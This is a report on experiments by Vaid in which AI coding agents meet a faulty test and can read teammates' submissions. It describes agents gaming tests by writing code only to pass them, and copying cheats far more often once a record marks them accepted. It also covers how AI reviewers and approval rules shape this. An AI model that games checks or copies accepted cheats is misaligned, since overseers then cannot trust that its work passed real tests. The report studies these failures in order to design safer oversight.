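Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents were supposed to submit an honest solution or report the faulty test, and were not allowed to write code just to pass it. In most of the 17 experiments, they could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

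Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This resembles the way NASA's reviewers came to treat each accepted flight as grounds for accepting the next. A log of approved changes could have the same effect on operations agents. If an automated check once accepts a restart that skips the health test, agents that read the log may start skipping the test too.

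In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked "rejected", 59 (34%) went on to cheat. Copying may not explain all of these cases, because in another experiment 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone's work, after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 did. How much of the 34% came from copying therefore depends on what the instructions said about acceptance. Vaid's stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only the label on the same cheat. Agents copied it much more often if the record said "accepted".

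Telling an operations agent that "requests that match a template are approved automatically" could encourage it to make its request match, even if the sentence is only meant as background. It would be safer to leave the approval rules in the executor, where the agent doesn't need to read them.

Adding a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance helped only partly, cutting copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes.

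This evidence all comes from programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so nobody knows how often one would arise and spread among agents that manage live systems. Results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's. A company would therefore have to test the agents it uses.

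An AI reviewer is still worth having, since this one stopped nearly every cheat it saw. But its rejections should go to the engineers, and the working agents should probably not be able to read the rejected work. Vaid suggests testing whether removing that work stops the cheating from spreading, and recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For a restart, the test could be a health check run by the executor, which has no other agents to copy.
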